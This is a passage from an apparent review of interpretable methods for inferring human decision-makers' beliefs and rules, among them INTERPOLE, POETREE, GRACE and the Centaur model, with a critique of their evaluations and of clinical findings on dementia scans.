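Having few parameters conflicts with accuracy for a similar reason. Each time the designer removes a parameter, the model becomes easier to read but leaves out something about the doctor, such as her habit of ordering extra tests on night shifts.

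### INTERPOLE

Hüyük and colleagues designed a method called INTERPOLE, short for interpretable policy learning, to meet their three requirements together. It updates beliefs by the general form of Bayes' rule,

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_{s} b_t(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,O(z_t\mid a_t,s').$$

$T$ and $O$ describe the doctor's beliefs, which may be wrong. $T$ gives the probability she assigns to a patient moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ gives the probability she assigns to seeing the result $z_t$ if the patient is in state $s'$.

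To turn beliefs into actions, INTERPOLE gives each action $a$ a *mean* $\mu_a$, which is a reference point among the possible beliefs. The closer the doctor's belief is to an action's mean, the more likely she is to take that action:

$$\pi(a\mid b) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\|b-\mu_a\|^2\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(-\eta\,\|b-\mu_{a'}\|^2\big)}.$$

The number $\eta$ measures how consistent she is. At zero she acts at random, and at very high values she always takes the action with the nearest mean. (Jarrett and colleagues use the same letter for a different quantity.)

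Suppose $\eta$ is 10, the mean for declaring "ill" is (1, 0) and the mean for testing is (0.5, 0.5), where the first number in each pair is the probability of illness. If a doctor's belief is (0.8, 0.2), its squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 from the mean for declaring "ill" and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 from the mean for testing. The exponentials are $e^{-0.8} = 0.449$ and $e^{-1.8} = 0.165$. The mean for declaring "healthy" is too far away to matter, so she declares "ill" with probability 0.449/(0.449 + 0.165), or 0.73.

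The means divide the possible beliefs into *decision regions*, one for each action, and the boundary between two regions is halfway between their means. In this example, the boundary is a belief of 0.75. After one positive test, the doctor's belief is 0.70 and she declares with probability 0.27. After two, her belief is about 0.84 and she declares with probability 0.87. An auditor can read the model as "she declares once she is about 75% sure".

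For the diagnosis problem, the model has seven parameters: how often she thinks the test errs for ill and for healthy patients, her starting belief, one mean for each of three actions, and $\eta$. INTERPOLE fits them by alternately estimating which states the patients were probably in and adjusting the parameters to make the recorded actions and results more probable. It stops when no adjustment increases that probability.

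Hüyük and colleagues used decision regions instead of a reward function for two reasons. With a reward function, each small adjustment of the parameters would require solving a planning problem, which is impractical when the beliefs are unknown too. They also think that a reward gives too little information about any particular action.

### What nine clinicians thought

Hüyük and colleagues fitted INTERPOLE to records of dementia patients and used it to look for late diagnoses and unnecessary brain scans. They then surveyed nine clinicians from four countries, without telling them which method was under test. They first asked the clinicians to choose among three views of the same patient: the latest scan order and results, the full history, and the path of the inferred beliefs. The path appeared as points in a triangle whose corners stood for normal function, mild cognitive impairment and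 dementia. All nine preferred the triangle. When asked to choose between a reward function and decision regions drawn on the triangle, seven preferred the regions.

If the clinicians had answered the second question by tossing a coin, at least seven of the nine would have picked the regions about one time in eleven, so that result is weak evidence. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the unanimous answer, but the wording of the questions limits what it means. Each question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it most readily. One clinician objected that the hypothesis about the patient was false. The hypothesis was that a scan had revealed the impairment, but a routine rating of the patient's symptoms had already shown it, and under the guidelines scans are used to exclude other causes. The same clinician still chose the triangle as the best expression of this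 hypothesis, and liked it very much, which suggests that a picture can express a wrong explanation clearly.

Others had trouble with the triangle itself. They asked how INTERPOLE calculated the points and what the scale along the sides meant. One noted that the triangle conveyed the least data of the three views. It also places normal function and dementia next to each other, although patients usually pass through mild impairment between the two.

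### Finding a doctor's mistaken belief

A survey cannot establish whether the inferred beliefs are right, because nobody knows what the real doctors believed. Hüyük and colleagues therefore simulated a doctor whose beliefs they knew. For each method, they measured how far the inferred beliefs were from hers and how large the error was in predicting when she would stop testing.

| Method | Error in stopping time | Error in beliefs (thousandths) |
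|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 5.38 | 0.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from records alone | 5.42 | 26.1 |

Both methods imitated when the doctor stopped about equally well, but only INTERPOLE came close to her beliefs. Someone who compared only the stopping times would have had no reason to prefer INTERPOLE.

In a harder experiment, the simulated doctor was wrong about her diagnostic test. It missed 40% of ill patients, but she thought it missed only 20%. She correctly believed that 40% of healthy patients test positive. She therefore considered a negative result 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely from a healthy patient as from an ill one, and two negatives in a row raised her confidence that the patient was healthy from 50% to 90%. With the real error rates, each negative result is only 1.5 times as likely from a healthy patient, and two of them justify 69% confidence.

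INTERPOLE put the doctor's threshold for declaring a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. A rival method used the same kind of decision regions, but first estimated how the test really performs and assumed that the doctor knew this. It reproduced much the same behaviour but put her threshold at about 70%. From the second estimate, the hospital would have concluded that she was content with weak evidence, when in fact she has a high standard and overrates the test.

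Both explanations fit a doctor who stops after two negatives, so the method must use other clues, such as how she reacts to mixed results. After one negative and one positive, an unbiased doctor is back to being 50% sure that the patient is healthy. The biased doctor gives more weight to the negative, so she is 60% sure and slightly more inclined to say that the patient is healthy.

These clues are faint, and in the test with the biased doctor, Hüyük and colleagues gave the method information that would not be available for a real doctor. They supplied her starting belief, how consistently she acted and the fact that patients' states did not change. They fixed the starting belief because they had found that different combinations of starting belief and test accuracy could fit equally well. As in the tests of Jarrett and colleagues, the simulated doctor also followed the kind of rule that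 INTERPOLE fits, which cannot be assumed of a real doctor.

INTERPOLE may also make a real doctor's bias look smaller than it is, because it favours parameters that make the test results probable, as well as the actions. If a doctor is wrong about a test's error rates, the rates she believes in predict its results badly, so the method pulls the estimate of her belief towards the true rates. This effect was evidently mild in the simulation. Hüyük and colleagues, like Jarrett and colleagues, claim only to describe how an agent behaves in effect.

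### Trees with a memory

In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) tried to explain doctors' decisions in a form doctors already use. Many clinical guidelines are decision trees, so the method fits a tree that starts from the patient's latest findings and ends in an action. Each leaf also passes on a list of numbers, which serves as a memory and can change the thresholds in the tree for the next visit. For a patient already diagnosed with dementia, for example, the fitted tree predicts that doctors will order no more scans, in line with published guidelines.

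Five British clinicians scored several models out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. A plain tree that considers only the current visit scored 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and a recurrent network 0.3. But the plain tree predicted scan orders hardly better than guessing, so it showed little about how the doctors in the records decided.

POETREE's memory is less readable than its branches. For the dementia data, the memory passed from one visit to the next is a list of eight numbers, none of which stands for anything a doctor would recognise. People can read the tree for a given visit, but they can't see why the earlier visits produced that tree.

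POETREE's branches also have to be simplified for display. While it learns, the model weighs all the findings together at each branch. The displayed tree keeps only the most important finding at each branch and applies a simple threshold to it. Pace and colleagues found that this could produce contradictions, such as a branch for patients with a low brain volume leading to another for patients whose volume isn't low. They removed such branches afterwards. The simplified tree was also slightly less accurate than the original, so the published accuracy is for the original, which is harder to read than the tree in the figures.

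Pace and colleagues also tested INTERPOLE on a simulated doctor who treats anyone who has tested positive in the last three steps. Her decisions depend more on the timing of positive tests than on a belief about the patient's condition. POETREE predicted her actions almost perfectly, while INTERPOLE did noticeably worse. Their claim that INTERPOLE cannot represent a drop in scans after a dementia diagnosis seems mistaken. They argue that the region for "no scan" would have to be in two pieces, which would be true if the disease stages lay along a line. But the stages are the corners of a triangle, and one straight boundary can separate the corner for mild impairment from the other two. The model could therefore represent this pattern, even if the fitted version did not.

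### A new rule for every patient

Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, gave up on finding one readable rule for all patients. In their method, a recurrent network reads the patient's history and produces the weights $\theta_t$ of a simple formula for the current decision:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{treat})}{P(\text{don't treat})} = \theta_t \cdot x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ contains the latest findings, such as temperature and blood pressure, along with a constant. A person can read off how much each finding counts for this patient now. In intensive-care records, for example, a high level of creatinine, a possible sign of kidney damage, made doctors less likely to continue a patient's antibiotics.

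Deuschel and colleagues compared predictions of two kinds of doctors' orders: brain scans for dementia patients and antibiotics in intensive care. Each score below is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a visit where doctors gave the order than to one where they didn't, so guessing would score 0.50. Some of the scores come from Pace and colleagues.

| Model | Brain scans | Antibiotics |
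|---|---|---|
| Tree for the current visit only | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 or 0.44 | 0.65 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| One logistic regression for everyone | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Contextualised policy recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Hüyük and colleagues reported the 0.60 for INTERPOLE, but Pace and colleagues got 0.44 when they ran it on nearly the same patients, so differences of a few hundredths between papers mean little. An ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings, predicted scans better than both INTERPOLE and POETREE.

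The table also casts doubt on the conclusion of Hüyük and colleagues and Pace and colleagues that making a model readable reduces its accuracy little or not at all. Both groups based this on their models doing about as well as a recurrent network, but their networks scored only 0.61 and 0.59 on the scans. The network of Deuschel and colleagues scored 0.72 on almost the same patients, so the readable models compared well at least partly because the networks they were compared with were weak.

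Deuschel and colleagues criticise INTERPOLE for not explaining how a belief relates to the observations behind it. This is partly a problem with the display. INTERPOLE uses an explicit rule, Bayes' rule with the doctor's estimated error rates, but for the dementia patients the rule involves dozens of numbers that the triangle doesn't show. The criticism applies more strongly to their own method, because a neural network turns the history into weights. A second version of their method breaks the final decision into a sum of contributions from every finding in the patient's history. It is just as accurate for scans and slightly less accurate for antibiotics. But a network still sets the weights in that sum, so a person can see how much an old result counted but not why.

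Sometimes none of this machinery is necessary. Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each combination of earlier findings, and this approach scored 0.71 on the scans. The number of combinations was manageable because the dementia records contain only a few kinds of finding, but it would not be with continuous measurements such as a patient's age.

### Rewards written as code

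Inverse reinforcement learning often represents a reward as a neural network, which is as hard to read as a cloned policy. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the reward as a short computer program. The language model writes several candidate programs from examples of expert and random behaviour. Each candidate is scored on how well it assigns high values to the expert's situations and low values to the others. The language model then revises a good candidate using the cases that candidate got wrong. This cycle can run for a hundred rounds.

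With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs correctly separated expert from random behaviour in all 20 tasks of a simple maze game. Agents trained on the programs' rewards succeeded 92% of the time in a test that mixed the tasks, compared with 31% for a well-known imitation method that used 2,000 demonstrations per task. The method struggles when the reward depends on images, because it is hard to write a few lines of code that recognise an object such as a cat.

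One of the programs gives 100 points when the target object is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise $1/(1+d)$ points, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest target. An earlier draft gave the 100 points when the target disappeared from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A reader can ask whether the object might disappear for another reason. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a particular order, the method often produced a reward that did not depend on the order. A person can find such a mistake by reading the program, and Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable counterexample easily fixes it.

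Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and writing the reward as readable code doesn't solve this problem. The points for being near the target help an agent learn, and when training fails, Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to add more guidance of this kind. This is sensible for a prescriptive model, but in a descriptive model the points would imply that the expert enjoys standing near the target, which the demonstrations give no reason to believe.

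It also does not fully answer Hüyük and colleagues' objection that rewards explain too little about single actions. The ideal doctor's reward is only three numbers, but few people could tell from them why she orders a third test after two positives, because they would first have to work out what each option is worth.

Decision regions have the opposite weakness. They immediately explain the third test, because her belief of 0.84 is still inside the region for testing, but they don't explain why the region ends where it does. "She wasn't sure enough" doesn't tell a patient much if they want to know how sure is enough. The reward explains the boundary, because it specifies how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than another test. An auditor investigating one patient probably needs the regions, and a hospital reviewing its standards needs the reward as well.

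### Can people use the explanations?

In a survey for *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 75% of 12 people said that each of two explanations made sense at first reading. These answers don't show whether people understood the explanations correctly, since Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that people's own impressions are a poor guide to their understanding.

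In one study, four agents learned to play the video game Ms Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and had to say which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
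|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Only the video helped much. The expected rewards were useful mainly for spotting the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With the highlighted images, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, perhaps because people and neural networks rely on different parts of the screen for a given goal.

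People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. For descriptions of the next action, people were less accurate when they felt more confident. This weakens the evidence from clinicians who said which picture they preferred or how well they understood it. The agents in this experiment were neural networks playing a game. Clinicians reading about familiar diseases may judge their own understanding better, but the surveys of clinicians did not test this.

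The result also bears on whether to explain single actions or whole tasks. People learned almost nothing about the agent's goal from an accurate explanation of its next move, but seeing what it would go on to do helped considerably. They may learn just as little about a doctor's goal from INTERPOLE's explanation of why she ordered one scan.

More demanding studies ask people to use an explanation to complete a task. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people read a decision tree and worked out which action it would output in Ms Pac-Man, which directly tests whether the tree is simulatable. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asks people who are not AI experts to find the cause of an agent's failure, and compares those who receive explanations with those who don't.

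Researchers could test INTERPOLE in a similar way. They would show one group of clinicians the inferred beliefs of several simulated doctors, show another group only the doctors' raw records, and ask both groups to identify the doctor who trusts her diagnostic test too much. Because the doctors are simulated, the researchers would know the right answer.

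## Does predicting behaviour well amount to explaining it?

Deuschel and colleagues found that a recurrent network predicted doctors' antibiotic orders slightly better than any readable model in their comparison, but nobody could tell from its weights why a doctor continued or stopped the drug. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether such a model leaves anything unexplained.

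### As if they had done the sums

Milton Friedman gave the classic argument for judging theories by their predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He imagined an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them at a glance. The player doesn't do this, but the hypothesis still predicts his shots, because an expert must be able to reach roughly the same results. Friedman applied the same reasoning to the theory that firms maximise profits. He thought that if the theory predicts what firms do, the fact that their managers never do the calculation is no objection to it.

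Defenders of revealed preference similarly hold that "she prefers A to B" means only that she picks A when she could have had B. Gul and Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that findings about the brain cannot refute an economic model, because the model makes no claims about the brain. (The intentional stance in philosophy, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, is closely related.) On this view, the penalty of 26 that inverse reinforcement learning finds for a doctor who stops at a lead of two is only a compact description of when she stops.

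The as-if view is attractive when several rewards predict the same actions, because a theorist who claims only to predict behaviour does not have to choose between them. But the theorist still has to say which actions the theory should predict. To predict what the doctor will do with a better test, for example, they have to work out whether the doctor's past choices came from a mild penalty or an overrated test, just as a psychologist would.

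Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe what she does, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. If a doctor works a colleague's night shift because she promised to, her choice does not show that the shift is good for her.

### Naming the mechanism

Psychologists who model mental processes expect an explanation to name states or steps that occur in the person. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, treat mechanisms as the foundation of any theory of cognition. Their examples are Soar and ACT-R, two long-running projects that specify how the parts of the mind work together and apply the same mechanisms to many tasks. Such theories rule out some patterns of behaviour, and Orr and colleagues write that no serious one would allow memories that become easier to retrieve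 as time passes, or better recall of long lists than of short ones.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, compare programs that only match human output to aeroplanes, which fly but do not explain how birds fly. They warn against the "ascription fallacy" of concluding that a machine that performs like a person must also work like one. *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026) goes further, arguing that cognitive models should not have to provide numerical predictions at all.

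The realists are right that good predictions can come from a wrong account. In the simulated tests of INTERPOLE, two methods predicted about equally well when a doctor would stop testing, but only one recovered her beliefs. Still, giving up numerical prediction seems a mistake, because it is one of the main ways to discover that a proposed mechanism is wrong.

Realists also have to decide how much of the mechanism a model must share. Da Pelo and colleagues recall an old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Their scoring system gives half its marks for mechanisms, a quarter for the range of tasks and a quarter for matching human performance. Its list of mechanisms comes from existing theories, so a correct model could score badly if it used a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

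### How much is there to explain?

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how economists use accurate black-box models to find out what their theories miss. If a black box predicts much better than a theory from the same information, the theory has missed some regularity. If it predicts no better, new formulas probably won't help, and researchers need to record something else about the people or their circumstances.

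A measure called *completeness* makes this exact:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

Each $E$ is an average prediction error. Suppose a program that always predicts the doctor's most common action has an error of 1.0, the theory that she stops at a lead of two has an error of 0.7, and the best possible prediction from her patients' test results has an error of 0.6. The theory removes 0.3 of a possible 0.4, so it is 75% complete. No theory based on test results alone could remove the other 0.6, which comes from chance and from things the records leave out, such as her night shifts.

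In a laboratory, researchers can find the best achievable error by asking many people the same question and using their typical answer as the prediction. Hospital cases rarely repeat exactly, so researchers have to use a flexible machine-learning program instead, and it may miss things too. If more data would lower the program's error from 0.6 to 0.4, the theory of the doctor is only 50% complete.

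According to Liang, economic models are nearly complete for some problems, such as predicting what sum people consider as good as a lottery with two possible prizes, but fall far short for others. One leading model of how people learn in a repeated game was only about 30% complete.

A theory can have high completeness and explain nothing. For example, a table of the doctor's usual action after every possible history would be 100% complete. *Restrictiveness* measures whether a theory could have fitted almost any data. To calculate it, researchers generate random data, fit the theory to them as closely as possible and divide the theory's average error by that of a naive model. A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random data no better than the naive model.

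Prospect theory assumes that people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, and it predicts the value people put on two-prize lotteries very well. But a popular version of the theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 on those lotteries, so it would also have fitted a lot of hypothetical behaviour. It rules out more when lotteries have more possible prizes, so a good fit there would be better evidence for the theory.

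Liang also describes tests of *portability*, in which researchers train a model in one setting and use it in another. In a comparison of models of risky choice, black boxes predicted better within a setting, but economic models predicted better in new settings, particularly those with different lotteries. Friedman could welcome this result as much as any realist, since it gives even someone who cares only about prediction a reason to prefer a theory with some structure.

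However, these measures cannot settle the dispute between them, because all three depend only on what a theory predicts. The theory that the doctor wants correct diagnoses would get the same scores as the theory that the doctor is anti-rational and wants wrong ones.

### Centaur

The dispute became heated in 2025, when Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They rewrote the records of 160 experiments as plain text, so that each participant's session reads as instructions followed by every choice and its result. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. To build Centaur, they added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, and trained those weights to predict the choices.

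Centaur's developers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared the model with specialised cognitive models, such as versions of prospect theory and reinforcement learning. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, which are lower when a model assigns higher probability to people's actual choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
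|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models' score of 0.56. Centaur predicted better than the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments that had one. Its advantage is real but not huge, and Llama predicted nearly as well as the specialised models before it was trained on any of these data.

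The other rows need careful reading. In the row with three options, guessing evenly would score 1.10, so the specialised model had hardly transferred to the new task. The logic questions came from a law school admission test. If they kept the real exam's five options, guessing evenly would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. In that case, Centaur's advantage over Llama would show that the extra training helped, but not that Centaur predicts people's logical reasoning well.

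Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better than Llama's, and that its uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time. The people in the original study showed a similar pattern.

### What did Centaur learn?

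Critics have raised two separate questions: whether Centaur predicts people for the right reasons, and whether it would explain them even if it did.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. On some tasks it beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but on others it did worse than them when the history of choices was missing. Similarly, if the doctor tends to order tests in bursts, a program could predict her next order from her last ten without learning anything about how she diagnoses patients.

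*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a similar result for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Without the instructions, its predictions were worse but still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks. On two of the four, they were better even when the text contained only the participant's choices. In another version, the instructions told Centaur to answer J every time. It did not follow this instruction and again predicted better than the specialised models.

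The paper concludes that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The order to answer J is a poor test of this, because the records still came from people who had never seen the order and who pressed other keys. A good predictor should stop predicting J after a few choices show that the participant is ignoring the order. The experiments without instructions are more informative, because they show that a model can beat the specialised models without a description of the task. Beating those models is therefore weak evidence that Centaur has captured how people think about the task.

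Another test is to have Centaur generate a whole session, in which, like a cloned policy, it continues from its own choices instead of a person's. When Binz and colleagues tried this on a task of choosing between two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from people's.

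The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran further tests on Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes this sort of failure to the absence of even the most basic limits of human cognition, and adds that a model without such failures might still offer no theoretical insight.

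Orr and colleagues make the same point about mechanisms, arguing that the method behind Centaur could reproduce nearly any regular pattern, including memories that improve with time. In Liang's terms, its restrictiveness would be close to zero. The result with the artificial agent doesn't answer this argument, because restrictiveness depends on what Centaur could have learned from different data, and the result only covers what it predicts after training on people.

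Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general language models a description of one of the tasks, without training them on Psych-101. Some fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, which the researchers take as evidence that a good fit requires no special insight into human thinking. But the comparison used only 300 decisions, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models are equally good.

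*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) denies that Centaur is general. The paper describes an imaginary demon that compares any two experiments by the goal, surroundings and procedure of whoever performs them. The 160 experiments are different tasks for people, but Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. For Centaur, the demon would therefore judge the two experiments in each of the 12,720 pairs to be identical.

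This is a good description of what Centaur does, but the conclusion depends heavily on counting the procedure as part of the task. By that standard, no program that predicts every experiment the same way could be general, however well it predicted them. The argument is more convincing as a reminder that Centaur models the record of an experiment and is closer to an onlooker than to a participant.

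The original paper already contains part of a reply to these critics. In it, Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory and leave turning it into one to future research. (Orr and colleagues say that an earlier draft made the stronger claim that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition.) Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that, when the paper appeared, Binz said other researchers needed to validate Centaur and that this was probably the worst version there would ever be. For its later article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's authors about the results without instructions, but they had not responded by publication.

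### From a black box to a short theory

Binz and colleagues also show how a black box can help produce an explanation. They used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Their method had three steps.

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
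2. They turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the model did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the best expert.

They scored the models by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. The first model scored 181.7. The revised model, a rule that can be stated in one sentence, scored 71.7, about the same as the 72.5 scored by Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters.

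The fit alone may not support the conclusion that people combine two rules of thumb instead of weighing up all the ratings. Following the best expert who distinguishes between the products gives the same choices as adding up the ratings with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Counting the ratings gives every expert a weight of 1. Averaging the two scores gives weights of 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which is another way to weigh up all the ratings. If the revised model combines the rules like this, it predicts the same choices as someone using those weights would make, and a realist would need other evidence to decide which process people use.

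*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have also used Centaur to repeatedly refine a readable model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur.

Economists had already used the approach with simpler black boxes. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg examined games in which a machine-learning program predicted people's moves correctly and the best economic model did not. The economic model had ignored that people avoided risk in these games. Adding risk aversion alone let the model match the program, and the new model also predicted moves in other games well.

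Other researchers studied the repeated game in which the learning model was only 30% complete, and asked which information the black box relied on. They found that players divided their moves into two groups and tended not to repeat moves from the same group. A model that included this habit also matched the best black box. In both cases a person had to recognise the pattern in the results, though Liang suggests that language models might take over some of this work.

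### Language models expect people to be rational

A language model without Centaur's training also makes assumptions about how people decide. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. For example, one gamble might pay 4 points with 80% probability, and the other 3 points for certain. The first has the higher *expected value*, 3.2 points, but many people prefer the certain 3.

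Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict what a person would choose. The table shows their results when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The first column shows how closely the predictions, or people's actual choices, followed the rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value. The second column shows how closely the predictions matched people's choices. A perfect match would be 1.

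| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The format makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because the models gave a single answer for each choice, as the expected-value rule does, while the human figures are shares of people. If those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their correlation with a yes-or-no rule could not exceed about 0.87. The human correlation is still far below that. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

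In a test of the reverse problem, inferring preferences from choices, language models read about 47 decisions by someone choosing between groups of sweets. They judged how strongly each decision showed that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a model that assumes rational choice. People also assume that others choose rationally. Language models may seem so human because they behave as people expect others to behave.

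This is a serious problem for anyone who uses language models in place of experimental subjects. A policy tested on simulated people who always take the better gamble could fail with real people. Liang describes other studies in which language models were more generous than the typical person, varied less from one answer to the next and gave suspiciously accurate answers to general-knowledge questions.

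The question also matters for inferring goals. A language model that assumes the doctor is rational could misread her early diagnoses, just as inverse reinforcement learning does. The strong agreement with human judges in the experiment with sweets would not rule this out, because the judges could make the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to simulate people, including their shortcuts and errors, and a separate model, without those shortcuts and errors, to meet people's expectations. The models they tested date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. Among those tested, the more capable models generally modelled people as more rational, and the correlation between their predictions and people's choices levelled off at about 0.6, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

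Training a language model on people's real choices can improve its predictions. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier language model trained on the same collection of gambles predicted people about as well as purpose-built machine-learning models. But such training might not change what a model infers from somebody's choices, since people choose irrationally themselves and still assume that others are rational.

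## What have explanatory models found about human decision-makers?

Mihaela van der Schaar's research group has applied four explanatory methods to medicine, including INTERPOLE and the model of limited capacity. Three of the applications use real records of doctors deciding whether to scan a patient who may have dementia or whether to accept a donor liver. The results are specific enough for a hospital to act on, but the records don't include what the doctors believed, so checking the explanations requires other evidence.

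### Late diagnoses and unnecessary scans

The dementia records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that follows healthy older people and people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Hüyük et al. and Jarrett et al. both started with 1,737 patients and kept only visits that included a standard rating of symptoms and followed one another at six-month intervals. This left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each. The only action in either model is whether to order an MRI scan, which measures the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

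Hüyük and colleagues fitted INTERPOLE, their model of doctors' beliefs and decision regions, to all the records and then looked for patients whose treatment differed from the fitted pattern. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the model strongly favoured one. After a scan at the third visit, the inferred belief jumped to near-certainty that the patient was impaired. Hüyük and colleagues concluded that the doctors could have known about the impairment 12 months earlier, and found the same kind of delay in 6.5% of patients.

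They count a diagnosis as late if it meets two conditions:

1. At some visit the patient had no scan, although the fitted model considered a scan the more likely action.
2. A later scan raised the inferred belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%.

Both conditions depend on the model's own estimates, and neither uses the date when a doctor recorded a diagnosis. So "late" only means later than the fitted model predicts. Even doctors who followed the model exactly would produce some late diagnoses, because the model is probabilistic. If the chance of a scan is 70% at each visit, 9% of patients will not get a scan at either of their first two visits. To tell whether 6.5% is high, investigators would need to generate artificial records from the fitted model and count the late diagnoses in them.

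INTERPOLE also did not predict scan orders much better than guessing would, so when a doctor's decision differs from the model's, the model may be wrong about usual practice.

The jump in belief may not come from the scan either, because INTERPOLE takes in the scan result and the symptom rating together. The clinician who made this point in the survey also cited a Cochrane review that concluded MRI is not accurate enough as an add-on test for diagnosing dementia early. If that is right, the doctors might have learned very little from an earlier scan.

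Hüyük and colleagues also found that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. They counted a scan as uninformative if it hardly changed the inferred belief and no other result would have changed it much. The second condition is sensible because a scan with a normal result can still be worth doing if an abnormal result would have changed the diagnosis.

The 19% figure cannot show how many scans a hospital could safely drop, because a change in belief counts as small if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average change. If the changes followed a bell curve, 31% of them would be small by this definition, however useful the scans were. The second condition then removes some of these scans from the count. If every scan moved beliefs twice as far, the average and the standard deviation would also double, and the result would still be 19%.

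Hüyük and colleagues broke both figures down by group.

| Patients | Late diagnoses | Uninformative scans |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.52% | 18.8% |
| Over 75 | 9.29% | 18.1% |
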